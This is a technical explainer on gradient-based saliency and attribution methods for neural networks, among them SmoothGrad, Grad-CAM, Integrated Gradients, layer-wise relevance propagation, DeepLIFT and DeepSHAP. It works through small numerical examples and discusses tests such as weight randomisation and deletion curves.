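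This average equals the gradient of the average score over the noisy copies. SmoothGrad therefore gives an exact sensitivity map for a blurred version of the model, which may behave differently from the original. SmoothGrad also does little to correct saturation. In the one-feature example, even noise of 0.4 (20% of the range from 0 to 2) gives an average gradient of only 0.006 at x = 2.

Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye because they had no correct maps for comparison. In a random sample of 200 images, they found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those from plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. This is evidence that the maps look plausible to people, but not that they are faithful to the network's reasoning. The researchers acknowledged that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, in which case smoothing would hide real information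 about it.

Some noise remains after averaging. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of it to copies with impossible pixel values. Half the random changes to a pixel already at maximum brightness push it out of range. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) lists NoiseGrad and FusionGrad as successors to SmoothGrad. NoiseGrad adds the noise to the network's weights instead of the image, and FusionGrad adds it to both.

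Vision transformers, a newer architecture, cut an image into square patches, and the grid of patches can show up in the saliency map. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) suppresses the grid by averaging over transformed copies of the image.

How the software draws a map also affects how noisy it looks. A few pixels often have far higher gradients than the rest, and unless the software caps them, for example at the 99th percentile, the map may be almost all black. Smilkov and colleagues found that ignoring the gradient's sign gave clearer maps for ordinary photographs, where an object such as a ball may be darker or lighter than its background. The sign is informative for the handwritten digits in their data, which are always white on black.

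### Guided backpropagation

Changing the backward pass can also produce cleaner maps. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation to visualise what activates a neuron. It differs from ordinary backpropagation only at ReLUs.

In an ordinary backward pass, a ReLU lets the signal through if its input was positive on the forward pass. An earlier method, the deconvolutional network, lets the signal through if the signal itself is positive, regardless of the ReLU's input. Guided backpropagation lets the signal through only if both the input and the signal are positive.

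| ReLU's forward input | Backward signal | Plain gradient | Deconvolutional network | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation produces much sharper maps, but Springenberg and colleagues note that these maps are not true gradients. Shrikumar and colleagues object that discarding negative gradients can hide features that lower the output. For ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2) at (3, 2), the gradient is (1, −1), but guided backpropagation gives (1, 0), as if x2 had no effect.

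The maps also depend surprisingly little on the chosen class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found that guided backpropagation produced nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog". Such a map may trace both animals in fine detail, but it can't explain why the network gave one class a higher score than the other. (Tests that randomise a network's weights have raised further doubts about these maps.)

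### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted maps that differ between classes, so they stopped the backward pass at the last convolutional layer instead of continuing to the pixels. A convolutional layer outputs many channels, each a coarse grid showing where the network detected a particular pattern in the image. In the last convolutional layer, these patterns may be parts of objects.

Let A(k, p) be the activation of channel k at grid cell p, and let y be the raw class score. Grad-CAM first gives each channel a weight, which is its gradient averaged over all the cells:

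α(k) = average over p of [∂y / ∂A(k, p)]

It then adds up the weighted channels and replaces negative totals with zero:

L(p) = ReLU(sum over k of α(k) · A(k, p))

Finally, it enlarges the grid to the size of the image by interpolating between cells. The ReLU keeps only evidence in favour of the class. Without it, the maps sometimes covered other objects too.

Grad-CAM had a top-five error of 46.4% on a standard test of locating objects with the VGG-16 network, compared with 51.5% for Simonyan and colleagues' method. But its grid for that network has only 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 256 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. Enlarging the grid makes the map look smooth but adds no detail. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged map by a guided backpropagation map, which restores fine detail but also brings back the problem of discarded negative signals.

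Averaging the gradient loses more spatial information, as this example with two channels and four cells shows. HiResCAM, a later method, multiplies activations by gradients cell by cell, without averaging the gradients first.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 activation | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Channel 1 gradient | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel 2 activation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
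| Channel 2 gradient | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Grad-CAM** | **2** | **0** | **0** | **2** |
| **HiResCAM, with a ReLU** | **8** | **0** | **0** | **0** |

The channel weights are 0.5 and −1. Grad-CAM makes the bottom right cell as bright as the top left, even though changing channel 1 there would not affect the score.

*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) addresses both losses. It arranges the gradients in a table with one row per cell and one column per channel, then splits the table into spatial patterns using singular value decomposition, a standard linear algebra technique. It keeps only the strongest one to three, which gives each channel a weight that varies from cell to cell. It also combines maps from two layers, one with a finer grid.

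They argue that an object should cover at least about four cells of the deepest layer's grid for a map to locate it reliably. In their brain scans, pituitary tumours covered 1.4% of the image on average, or 0.9 cells of an 8 by 8 grid. The table shows how often the brightest point of the map fell inside the tumour or, for everyday photographs, inside a box around the object.

| Method | All brain tumours | Pituitary tumours | Everyday photographs |
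|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 19.9% | 1.3% | 89.0% |
| HiResCAM | 25.4% | 5.7% | 91.4% |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, one layer | 25.8% | 7.3% | 91.2% |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 43.3% | 27.7% | 94.7% |

For pituitary tumours, Grad-CAM did no better than picking a pixel at random, although the classifier was 97.9% accurate. Most of the improvement came from adding the layer with a 30 by 30 grid. But the finer grid was not enough by itself. In a similar method that uses a single weight per channel, combining layers reduced the success rate on the tumours from 20.5% to 18.7%.

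These tests measure how well a map locates the tumour, but a classifier may legitimately use evidence outside it, such as surrounding swelling. The results also suggest that a map that locates the target better is not necessarily more faithful to the model. The strongest pattern accounts for only 30% to 35% of the gradient table (measured by sums of squares), and the five strongest together account for 63% to 69%. HiResCAM keeps the whole table, so it describes the effect of small changes in the layer more accurately, but SVD-Fusion CAM concentrated more of its brightness on the target even when it used the same single layer.

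### The same probabilities with a different map

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM usually explain a raw class score, but users see probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that the two can come apart. Softmax computes the probability of class i from the scores f1, f2 and so on:

p(i) = exp(f_i) / sum over j of exp(f_j)

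Adding the same function g(x) to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(g(x)), which cancels. The probabilities stay the same for every input, but the gradient of each score changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

Suppose a network scores cats and dogs using three features, and we add 10·x3 to both scores.

| | Original network | Altered network |
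|---|---|---|
| Cat score | 2·x1 | 2·x1 + 10·x3 |
| Dog score | x2 | x2 + 10·x3 |
| Probability of cat at (1, 1, 1) | 73% | 73% |
| Gradient of cat score | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 10) |
| Gradient of cat score minus dog score | (2, −1, 0) | (2, −1, 0) |

In the altered network, x3 is by far the brightest feature, yet it has no effect on the probabilities. The original gradient is also misleading, because it is zero for x2 even though raising x2 makes "cat" less likely. SmoothGrad would not remove the 10, since the added term has the same gradient at every input. The Shapley values of the cat score also change. With a baseline of zeros, the value for x3 goes from 0 to 10, so the problem is the choice of output rather than the use of gradients.

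Explaining probabilities avoids this problem but makes saturation worse. With two classes, the gradient of a probability p is p·(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference in scores, and at p = 0.9999 this factor is about 0.0001. Srinivas and Fleuret similarly note that gradients of the training loss are close to zero for confident predictions, so small amounts of noise can dominate them. They add that a small, rapidly oscillating term in the loss can change these gradients greatly while barely changing the loss itself.

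Class-score gradients often resemble the object, which is puzzling if they can be almost anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the scores also contain an implicit model of what each class looks like. We can read exp(f_i(x)) as proportional to how common image x is among images of class i. On this reading, the gradient points towards more typical images of the class, so it tends to follow the object's shape whether or not the classifier needs that shape to tell the classes apart.

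To test this, they trained four versions of a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One was trained normally, one had a penalty that brought its implicit model closer to the real images, one had a penalty that did the opposite, and one had a penalty on large gradients. They then set the pixels with the smallest gradients to the image's average value and measured how much accuracy each network kept.

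The networks with the first and last penalties did best, and the one with the opposite penalty did worst. These results might only have meant that some networks tolerate missing pixels better, so Srinivas and Fleuret used all four sets of maps to choose which pixels to remove from the ordinary network's inputs. Maps from the two better networks identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels more accurately than its own gradients did.

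A map can therefore do well on such a test without coming from the network it is supposed to explain, perhaps because it shows where the object is. The experiment is weaker evidence for the implicit model. The penalty on large gradients isn't designed to capture what images look like, but it produced more recognisable generated images than the penalty that is (an independent classifier recognised 80% of them, against 73%). Smoother gradients might explain much of the improvement. Srinivas and Fleuret also leave open why ordinary training would produce a good implicit model.

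Their argument proves that a misleading shared term is possible, but it doesn't show that ordinary networks contain a large one. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, though, so it doesn't directly keep such a term small. A clear outline of a dog in a class-score map is therefore poor evidence that the network used the outline to choose "dog".

Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using class-score gradients to interpret classifiers. If there is no alternative, they recommend using networks trained with one of the two helpful penalties. In their experiment, one penalty lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 76.6% and the other lowered it to 72.2%. Taking the gradient of the difference between two class scores needs no retraining and cancels any term the scores share, but the user has to choose a comparison class. A map for "dog rather than wolf" may look quite different from one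 for "dog rather than cat".

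## Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation

Gradient × input gives the small model's features scores of 2, 3 and 3, which add up to 8, although the output changes by only 5 from the baseline. The gradient at (1, 1, 1) measures the effects of x2 and x3 when both are fully present, and each has less effect near the baseline. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation correct for this in different ways. All three use the network's gradients or its individual neurons, and all three are designed to produce scores that add up to the change in output.

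### Averaging the gradient along a line

Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline b to the input x and averages the gradient along the way. The score of feature i is:

IG(i) = (x_i − b_i) · ∫ from 0 to 1 of ∂f/∂x_i at [b + t·(x − b)] dt

Here t is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. For the small model with a baseline of zeros, the line passes through the points (t, t, t), where the gradient is (2, 3t, 3t). The average of t is 1/2, so the scores are (2, 1.5, 1.5), the same as the Shapley values.

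The method also handles saturation. As x goes from 0 to 2, the gradient of 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is 1 for the first half of that range and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 1/2, and multiplying it by the change in x, which is 2, attributes the function's whole increase of 1 to x.

Completeness holds because each small step along the line changes the output by the sum, over all features, of each feature's step times its gradient. Adding up these changes along the whole line gives the prediction minus the baseline output.

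Software replaces the integral with an average over m points, usually at t = 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to approximate the integral within 5% for most networks, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. For the small model, ten points give (2, 1.65, 1.65), a total of 5.3, and 100 points give a total of 5.03. Using the middle of each interval instead of its end would give the exact answer here, because the gradient changes at a constant rate.

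Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the scores add up to roughly the right total, and using more points if they don't. For example, the function s(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 50x) rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 0.02, then stays flat up to x = 1. With 20 points, every gradient is zero, so the score is 0 instead of 1 and the check correctly fails. With 300 points, the score is still only 0.83.

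However, errors can cancel, so the check can pass even when the scores are wrong. For s(x1) − s(x2) at (1, 1), 20 points give scores of (0, 0) instead of (1, −1), and both pairs add up to zero.

### When the scores differ from Shapley values

For the model x2²·x3 at (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, both features equal t along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and the gradient is (2t², t²). Integrated Gradients therefore gives x2 a score of 2/3 and x3 a score of 1/3. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2, because the output is zero unless both are present.

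The difference comes from how finely we divide the features. Integrated Gradients corresponds to the Aumann–Shapley value, a cost-sharing method that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. Sundararajan and Najmi explain the connection by cutting each feature's change into equal pieces and treating every piece as a separate player. If we cut x2 and x3 into halves and average over every order of adding the four halves, x2's halves together get 0.583. With ten pieces per feature, x2 gets 0.65, and its share approaches 2/3 as the pieces get smaller. In a random order of many small pieces, both features rise at nearly the same rate, so the route stays close to the straight line.

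Sun and Sundararajan (2011) proved in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* that the two methods agree for every input and baseline exactly when the model is the sum of a multilinear function and a function in which each feature contributes separately. A multilinear function may multiply different features together but never multiplies a feature by itself. The small model has this form, but x2²·x3 doesn't.

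When a model multiplies powers of its features, each measured from the baseline, Integrated Gradients divides the output among the features in proportion to their exponents. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) give the example of one feature raised to the power of 100 and multiplied by another. Integrated Gradients attributes 100/101 of the output to the first feature, while the Shapley value splits the output equally, which they consider naive.

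But the exponent depends on how the feature is recorded. Suppose a model multiplies the area of a square carpet by its price per square metre. Integrated Gradients gives size 2/3 of the credit if the input is the side length, but 1/2 if the input is the area. The Shapley value gives size 1/2 in both cases, because it only compares the model's outputs with and without the feature's value.

The methods can also disagree about which features matter. For the function min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives the whole output of 1 to x1, because x1 is the smaller feature all along the line from the zero baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2, because raising either one alone from zero leaves the output at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

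Integrated Gradients needs much less computation than the Shapley value for images. Adding the pixels of a 100 by 100 image one at a time takes about 10,000 runs of the network for a single order, while Integrated Gradients takes at most a few hundred gradient calculations. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients runs the network on darkened copies of the photograph, while the Shapley value uses patchworks of black and original pixels, which Sundararajan and Najmi consider less realistic.

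### What makes the straight line special

Sundararajan and colleagues started from two axioms, sensitivity and implementation invariance. Sensitivity requires a nonzero score for a feature if the input and baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. Plain gradients fail this axiom because of saturation. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation fail implementation invariance.

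Integrated Gradients satisfies both, as do other path methods, which add up gradients along a different route from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and the null-player requirement. They also claimed that among single-path methods, only the straight line always gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values.

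Both claims turned out to need further conditions. The first relied on a theorem about sharing costs, where total cost never falls as demand rises and nobody pays a negative share. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions*, pointed out that neural networks don't work this way, and that paths which double back also satisfy the axioms. For x1·x2, such a path might visit these points in order:

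(0, 0) → (1, 0) → (1, 1) → (0, 1) → (0, 0) → (1, 0) → (1, 1)

On this path, x1 falls while x2 is 1 and rises only while x2 is 0, so x1 gets −1 and x2 gets 2. The total is correct, but a negative score for x1 makes little sense because raising x1 never lowers the output. Lundstrom and colleagues ruled out such results by adding an axiom that no score may be negative if no feature lowers the output as it moves from its baseline value towards its input value. The remaining methods are averages over paths on which no feature reverses direction. They include the Shapley value, which averages over paths that change one feature at a time.

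The second claim failed because the symmetry requirement applies only when two features have the same starting value and the same ending value. A path could be straight in those cases and bend in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, who credit this objection to Lerma and Lucas, added the requirement that scores must not depend on a feature's units or zero point. The path must then have the same shape for every input and baseline, and only a straight line meets that condition while treating interchangeable features equally.

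They also proved three uniqueness theorems that don't assume a path:

- One uses proportionality. If the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores must be proportional to the features' values, like the 180 and 36 for (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1).
- Another compares gradients. If one feature's gradient is at least as large as another's everywhere between the baseline and the input, its score per unit of change must be at least as large too.
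- The last requires products of powers to be divided by their exponents, and extends this to other smooth functions by approximating them with polynomials.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn acknowledge that proportionality seems more natural for investors sharing a return than for the features of a model, and they doubt that any single attribution method is best. Their theorems are mainly useful for showing what someone must accept to prefer Integrated Gradients to the Shapley value. The theorems don't help with a weakness that the two methods share. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that complete and linear methods like these can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds to changes in a feature.

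Integrated Gradients is sometimes undefined. For example, max(x1, x2) has no gradient where x1 = x2, and the whole line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies there. Software usually sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0, so here even Integrated Gradients depends on how the network computes the maximum. All the credit goes to x2 if the network uses ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2, and to x1 if it uses the equivalent ReLU(x2 − x1) + x1.

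### Black pixels and shifted inputs

Like gradient × input, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives black pixels no credit, because a feature that equals its baseline value always scores zero. Lundstrom and colleagues note that this is a problem if the network recognises a blackbird by its black feathers.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero for the class and contains no signal. A low score isn't enough, because someone could alter a photograph of a microscope almost invisibly so that its score for "elephant" is zero. If that photograph were the baseline, the map might show traces of the alteration. Black images and random noise both contain no signal. For text, the researchers replace each word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it in the network) with zeros, although this isn't a valid input.

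Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, showed how easily a baseline can go wrong. They trained a network on handwritten digits whose pixels ranged from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and made a second network for the shifted images, adjusting the first layer's biases to compensate. The two networks had the same weights and made the same predictions, with 98.3% accuracy. In a further test, they shifted the images by adding a checkerboard pattern to each one.

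| Method | Map after subtracting 1 | Map after adding a checkerboard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Same | Same |
| Gradient × input | Different | Different |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | Different | Different |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of the darkest pixel value | Same | Different |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Different | Different |

After the subtraction, zero means white instead of black, so the white strokes of the digit match a baseline of zeros and get no credit. With the checkerboard, the shifted version of a black image is no longer uniform, so even a uniform image of the darkest value doesn't match it. Kindermans and colleagues also designed a shift from a hand-drawn cat so that gradient × input would produce the drawing as its explanation of a digit.

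They concluded that methods which respond to such shifts are unreliable. This conclusion seems too strong for Integrated Gradients. Applying the same shift to the input and the baseline leaves every score unchanged, so the maps differed only because the baseline represented a different picture in each encoding. The problem can still arise in practice, because image software often subtracts the average colour before running the network, and a baseline of zeros then represents a mid-toned image, whatever the user intended.

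### More baselines and other paths

Averaging the maps from a black and a white baseline gives black pixels some credit. For a linear model, though, this is the same as using a single mid-grey baseline, so mid-grey pixels score zero instead. Using a blurred copy of the image as the baseline avoids introducing a foreign colour and measures what the fine detail contributed. But blurring hardly changes large areas of uniform colour, so the middle of the blackbird's wing would still get almost no credit.

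Expected gradients, which *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduced, removes the choice of a single baseline. It draws baselines from data, as marginal SHAP does, and takes the gradient at a random point on each line:

EG(i) = average over b and t of [(x_i − b_i) · ∂f/∂x_i at (b + t·(x − b))]

Suppose the small model's baseline is either (0, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 1), with equal probability. Integrated Gradients gives (2, 1.5, 1.5) for the first and (2, 3, 0) for the second, and expected gradients averages these to (2, 2.25, 0.75). With this method, a black pixel can get credit from any baseline image that is lighter at that point.

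Each random point takes only one gradient calculation, so developers can estimate the scores in small batches during training and penalise the network for relying on features in undesirable ways. These estimates have sampling error. With only the first baseline, a single random point gives a total anywhere between 2 and 8, and the average of 100 points is typically off by about 0.17. The points also lie on lines between different images, so the network's inputs look like double exposures.

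A matched baseline may suit some questions better than a random one. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) explains a language model's answer by comparing each prompt with a paired prompt that has a different answer. Its version of expected gradients keeps this pair fixed and randomises only the point on the line between the two, so it estimates the same scores as Integrated Gradients.

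Other methods keep the baseline but change the path. Lundstrom and colleagues describe one path that avoids regions where the gradient is noisy, and another that gradually removes blur from the image. The first path can produce cleaner maps, but it depends on the model, so the scores for a sum of two models need not equal the sums of their separate scores. The deblurring path avoids darkened images, but a pixel may get lighter and then darker again as the blur disappears, so the method can give a negative score to a pixel that can only raise the output.

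### Passing scores back through a layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output and passes it back one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, which are their values multiplied by the connecting weights. Take a layer of two neurons whose outputs the network adds together:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

At (3, 1), h1 is 4 and h2 is 2, so the output is 6.

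| Neuron | Share of the output | Passed to x1 | Passed to x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| h2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| **Total** | **6** | **6** | **0** |

The gradient here is (2, 0), so gradient × input also gives (6, 0). Sarpong and Commey note that this basic rule reduces to gradient × input in any ReLU network without biases. An active ReLU outputs its total input unchanged, so dividing by that input and multiplying by the output cancel out.

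Other rules give different scores. *Playing the Network Backward* describes the αβ rule, which handles positive and negative contributions separately. It multiplies the positive part by α and subtracts β times the negative part, with α − β = 1 to preserve the total. With α = 1 and β = 0, h2 passes its whole share to x1, and the scores become (5, 1), which do not show that x2 lowers h2.

When neurons have biases, the inputs' relevance scores may not add up to the network's output. If we change the second neuron to ReLU(x1 − x2 − 1), its output falls to 1 and the network's output falls to 5. Under the basic rule, x1 and x2 still get 6 and 0, and the remaining −1 goes to the bias. Many programs also add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which absorbs some of the relevance. Attention and normalisation layers in transformers cause larger losses, and special rules such as AttnLRP are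 designed to handle them.

DeepLIFT instead compares each neuron with its state at the baseline. From (0, 0) to (3, 1), the input to the changed second neuron rises by 2, from −1 to 1, but the neuron's output rises by only 1, from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT therefore halves the contributions of 3 and −1 to 1.5 and −0.5. Adding the 3 and 1 from h1 gives (4.5, 0.5), which sums to 5. For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.01, DeepLIFT gives x a score of 0.01, whereas gradient × input gives 10.01.

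Integrated Gradients also gives (4.5, 0.5), because the second neuron is active for exactly half of the line. DeepLIFT gets this result with one backward pass instead of many. Sarpong and Commey report that the two methods converge when the change from baseline to input is made in small enough steps. With larger steps and several layers, they can differ, because DeepLIFT's average slopes don't combine across layers the way gradients do.

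For example, these two networks always give the same output:

- ReLU(ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2) − 1)
- ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

Two networks that compute the same function both output 1 at the input (3, 1). With a baseline of zeros, DeepLIFT attributes (1.5, −0.5) to the two inputs for the first network and (2, −1) for the second, while Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. Sundararajan and colleagues object to DeepLIFT's differing attributions because training might settle on either network for unimportant reasons, such as the random starting weights.

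### DeepSHAP

Lundberg and Lee built DeepSHAP by combining DeepLIFT's backward pass with Shapley values. It computes Shapley values for simple network components, where a direct formula exists, and multiplies the results together layer by layer. It then averages over several baselines to estimate marginal SHAP scores much faster than sampling coalitions would.

DeepSHAP's estimate is exact for a linear network. It is also exact for a sum of components that don't feed into one another, if each component's Shapley values are exact. If the product in the small model is treated as one component, x2 and x3 share its 3 units equally, and DeepSHAP gives the correct values (2, 1.5, 1.5).

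This can fail even for a single ReLU neuron, because the neuron is a weighted sum followed by an activation. DeepSHAP solves each step exactly, but for ReLU(x1 − x2) at (3, 1) with a baseline of zeros, its combined scores are (3, −1), while the Shapley values of the whole neuron are (2.5, −0.5). When x1 is at its baseline, the neuron outputs 0 with or without x2, and DeepSHAP's fixed multiplier doesn't account for this.

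Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate the same problem with the function x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1). If a network multiplies x1 by x2 first and then by x3, DeepSHAP gives half the credit to x3 and a quarter to each of the others. If it multiplies x2 by x3 first, x1 gets half instead. The correct Shapley values are 1/3 each.

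## Testing whether an attribution reflects the model

Checking an attribution directly requires knowing what the model relied on, which is what the attribution is supposed to show. Even full knowledge of a model may not determine the correct scores, as with x2 and x3 in the small model. Researchers therefore use indirect tests. Some damage the model and check whether the attribution changes. Others remove the highest-scoring features and measure how the prediction changes, or build a task that a model can solve only by using certain features and check whether the attribution highlights them.

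### Networks with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a map can't help debug a network if an untrained network would produce the same map. They replaced trained weights with random ones and compared the maps before and after. In the cascading version of this test, they started by randomising the output layer, then randomised each layer below it in turn until the whole network was random. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others trained. They ran these tests on Inception v3, a large image classifier that they randomised in 17 stages, and on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

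In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. If its maps still look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps don't reflect what the correctly trained network learned about the relation between images and labels.

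Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. Two were rank correlations of the scores, one with their signs and one without. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch, and the fourth was the correlation between histograms of edge directions. On all four measures, the average similarity between a gradient map and random noise was within 0.002 of zero.

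| Method | Map after randomising the weights | Map after training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changes substantially | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes and becomes more fragmented |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | Still shows the object, but with different signs | Still shows the object, but with different signs |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes somewhat, but still marks most of the digit |

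Adebayo and colleagues concluded that plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed their tests, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. For one network, which estimated a child's age from an X-ray, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a network with entirely random weights.

The mixed result for gradient × input comes from the multiplication. Take a linear model of four pixels, two black and two white:

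| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trained weight | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Trained score | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Random weight | −0.9 | 0.4 | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| Random score | 0 | 0 | −0.7 | 0.5 |

The two sets of scores have a rank correlation of −0.33, but if their signs are ignored, they rank the pixels identically and the correlation is 1. The white pixels stand out in both maps because the calculation includes the photograph, so someone looking only at brightness could easily mistake the random model's map for a real explanation.

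Adebayo and colleagues also compared the saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. The detector uses no network or training data, yet its output closely resembled some of the maps, especially those from guided backpropagation.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" explains why saliency maps can resemble the output of an edge detector, using a network that slides a single 3 by 3 filter over an image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby ReLUs are active. Across a uniform area, the pattern of active ReLUs is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant. Near an edge the pattern differs, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter's weights are random.

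### The dispute over randomisation tests

The results depend partly on how researchers process the maps. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) notes that Integrated Gradients passes the cascading test if the scores keep their signs but fails if the signs are removed.

The result also depends on the task. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so even a random network responds mainly to the digit. Faithful maps of the trained and random networks would both highlight it, and their similarity would not be evidence for or against the attribution method. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect which digits were incomplete. The guided backpropagation maps for this network clearly differed from those for a random network.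 Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the earlier failure might be an artifact of the tasks.

Binder and colleagues raised a more basic problem: random noise does extremely well on the test. One factor in the SSIM of two patches A and B is:

(2 · covariance of A and B + c) / (variance of A + variance of B + c)

Here c is a small constant. The factor is 1 for identical patches. If either map is unrelated noise, the covariance and the factor are both about zero, which counts as the greatest possible sensitivity to the weights in this test. Gradients in ReLU networks fluctuate much like noise, so plain gradients may do well on the test partly because they are noisy.

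Randomising from the top also leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a feature, the random layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should give it a low score both before and after randomisation. Strongly active neurons also tend to stay influential. Suppose ten neurons are ten times as active as ten others, and all twenty feed into a neuron with random weights. If the strong group raises that neuron's input, a theorem by Binder and colleagues implies that the weak group has only about a 3% chance of raising it by more.

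In one experiment, Binder and colleagues randomised a late layer of ResNet-34, a network with skip connections that carry signals past some of its layers. The class scores remained clearly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should also have stayed similar. They concluded that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map, but that researchers shouldn't use it to rank methods that pass. Several of them had helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation, which does poorly in such rankings, but their argument about noise still holds.

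The order of randomisation can change the result considerably. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tests a method for explaining why a network places two inputs close together or far apart. Randomising any one of the first three layers reduced the correlation with the original map to about 0.1, while randomising only the fourth left it at 0.92.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two revised tests in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One of them, Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test), randomises the network from the bottom up and averages the maps over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing them. Gradient-based methods did worse once this averaging removed their noise, while the results for guided backpropagation barely changed. But the largest gap in similarity between methods fell only slightly, from 0.38 to 0.34 for one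 network and from 0.50 to 0.46 for another.

Their other test, Efficient MPRT, randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

(complexity after − complexity before) / complexity before

A map's complexity is the entropy of a histogram of its scores, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many values. Measuring complexity avoids comparing the maps pixel by pixel, but a histogram doesn't record where the scores are. If randomisation changed a map from (5, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 5), the test would detect no change.

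Guided backpropagation ranked above plain gradients and SmoothGrad on Efficient MPRT, which reverses the 2018 result. A map of random scores did not always rank last on either the original or the efficient test. Hedström and colleagues also measured whether the tests' results stayed stable under minor disturbances and changed under severe ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and the efficient one between 0.55 and 0.74, depending on the dataset, network and group of methods.

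Every evaluated method produced a map that changed to some degree when the network was randomised, so all of them passed the yes-or-no version of the test. Passing is weak evidence that an attribution reflects the model, because it shows only that the map depends on the weights, and noise generated from the weights would pass too. A failure is more informative, if the trained and randomised networks should have different maps.

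More recent versions of the test include better controls. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which describes a tool for inspecting climate and weather models, compares the trained model's map with maps from five random models, and compares both kinds of map with the input. The comparison with the input can reveal a map that mostly copies the input, as in the four-pixel example.

### Deletion and insertion curves

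Another approach leaves the model alone and changes the input. *RISE* (2018), which introduced an attribution method based on randomly masked images, also proposed two tests that have become standard. The deletion test works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels by score, from highest to lowest.
2. Replace them in that order, a few at a time, with a neutral value such as black or the average colour.
3. Record the probability of the class after each step.
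4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve.

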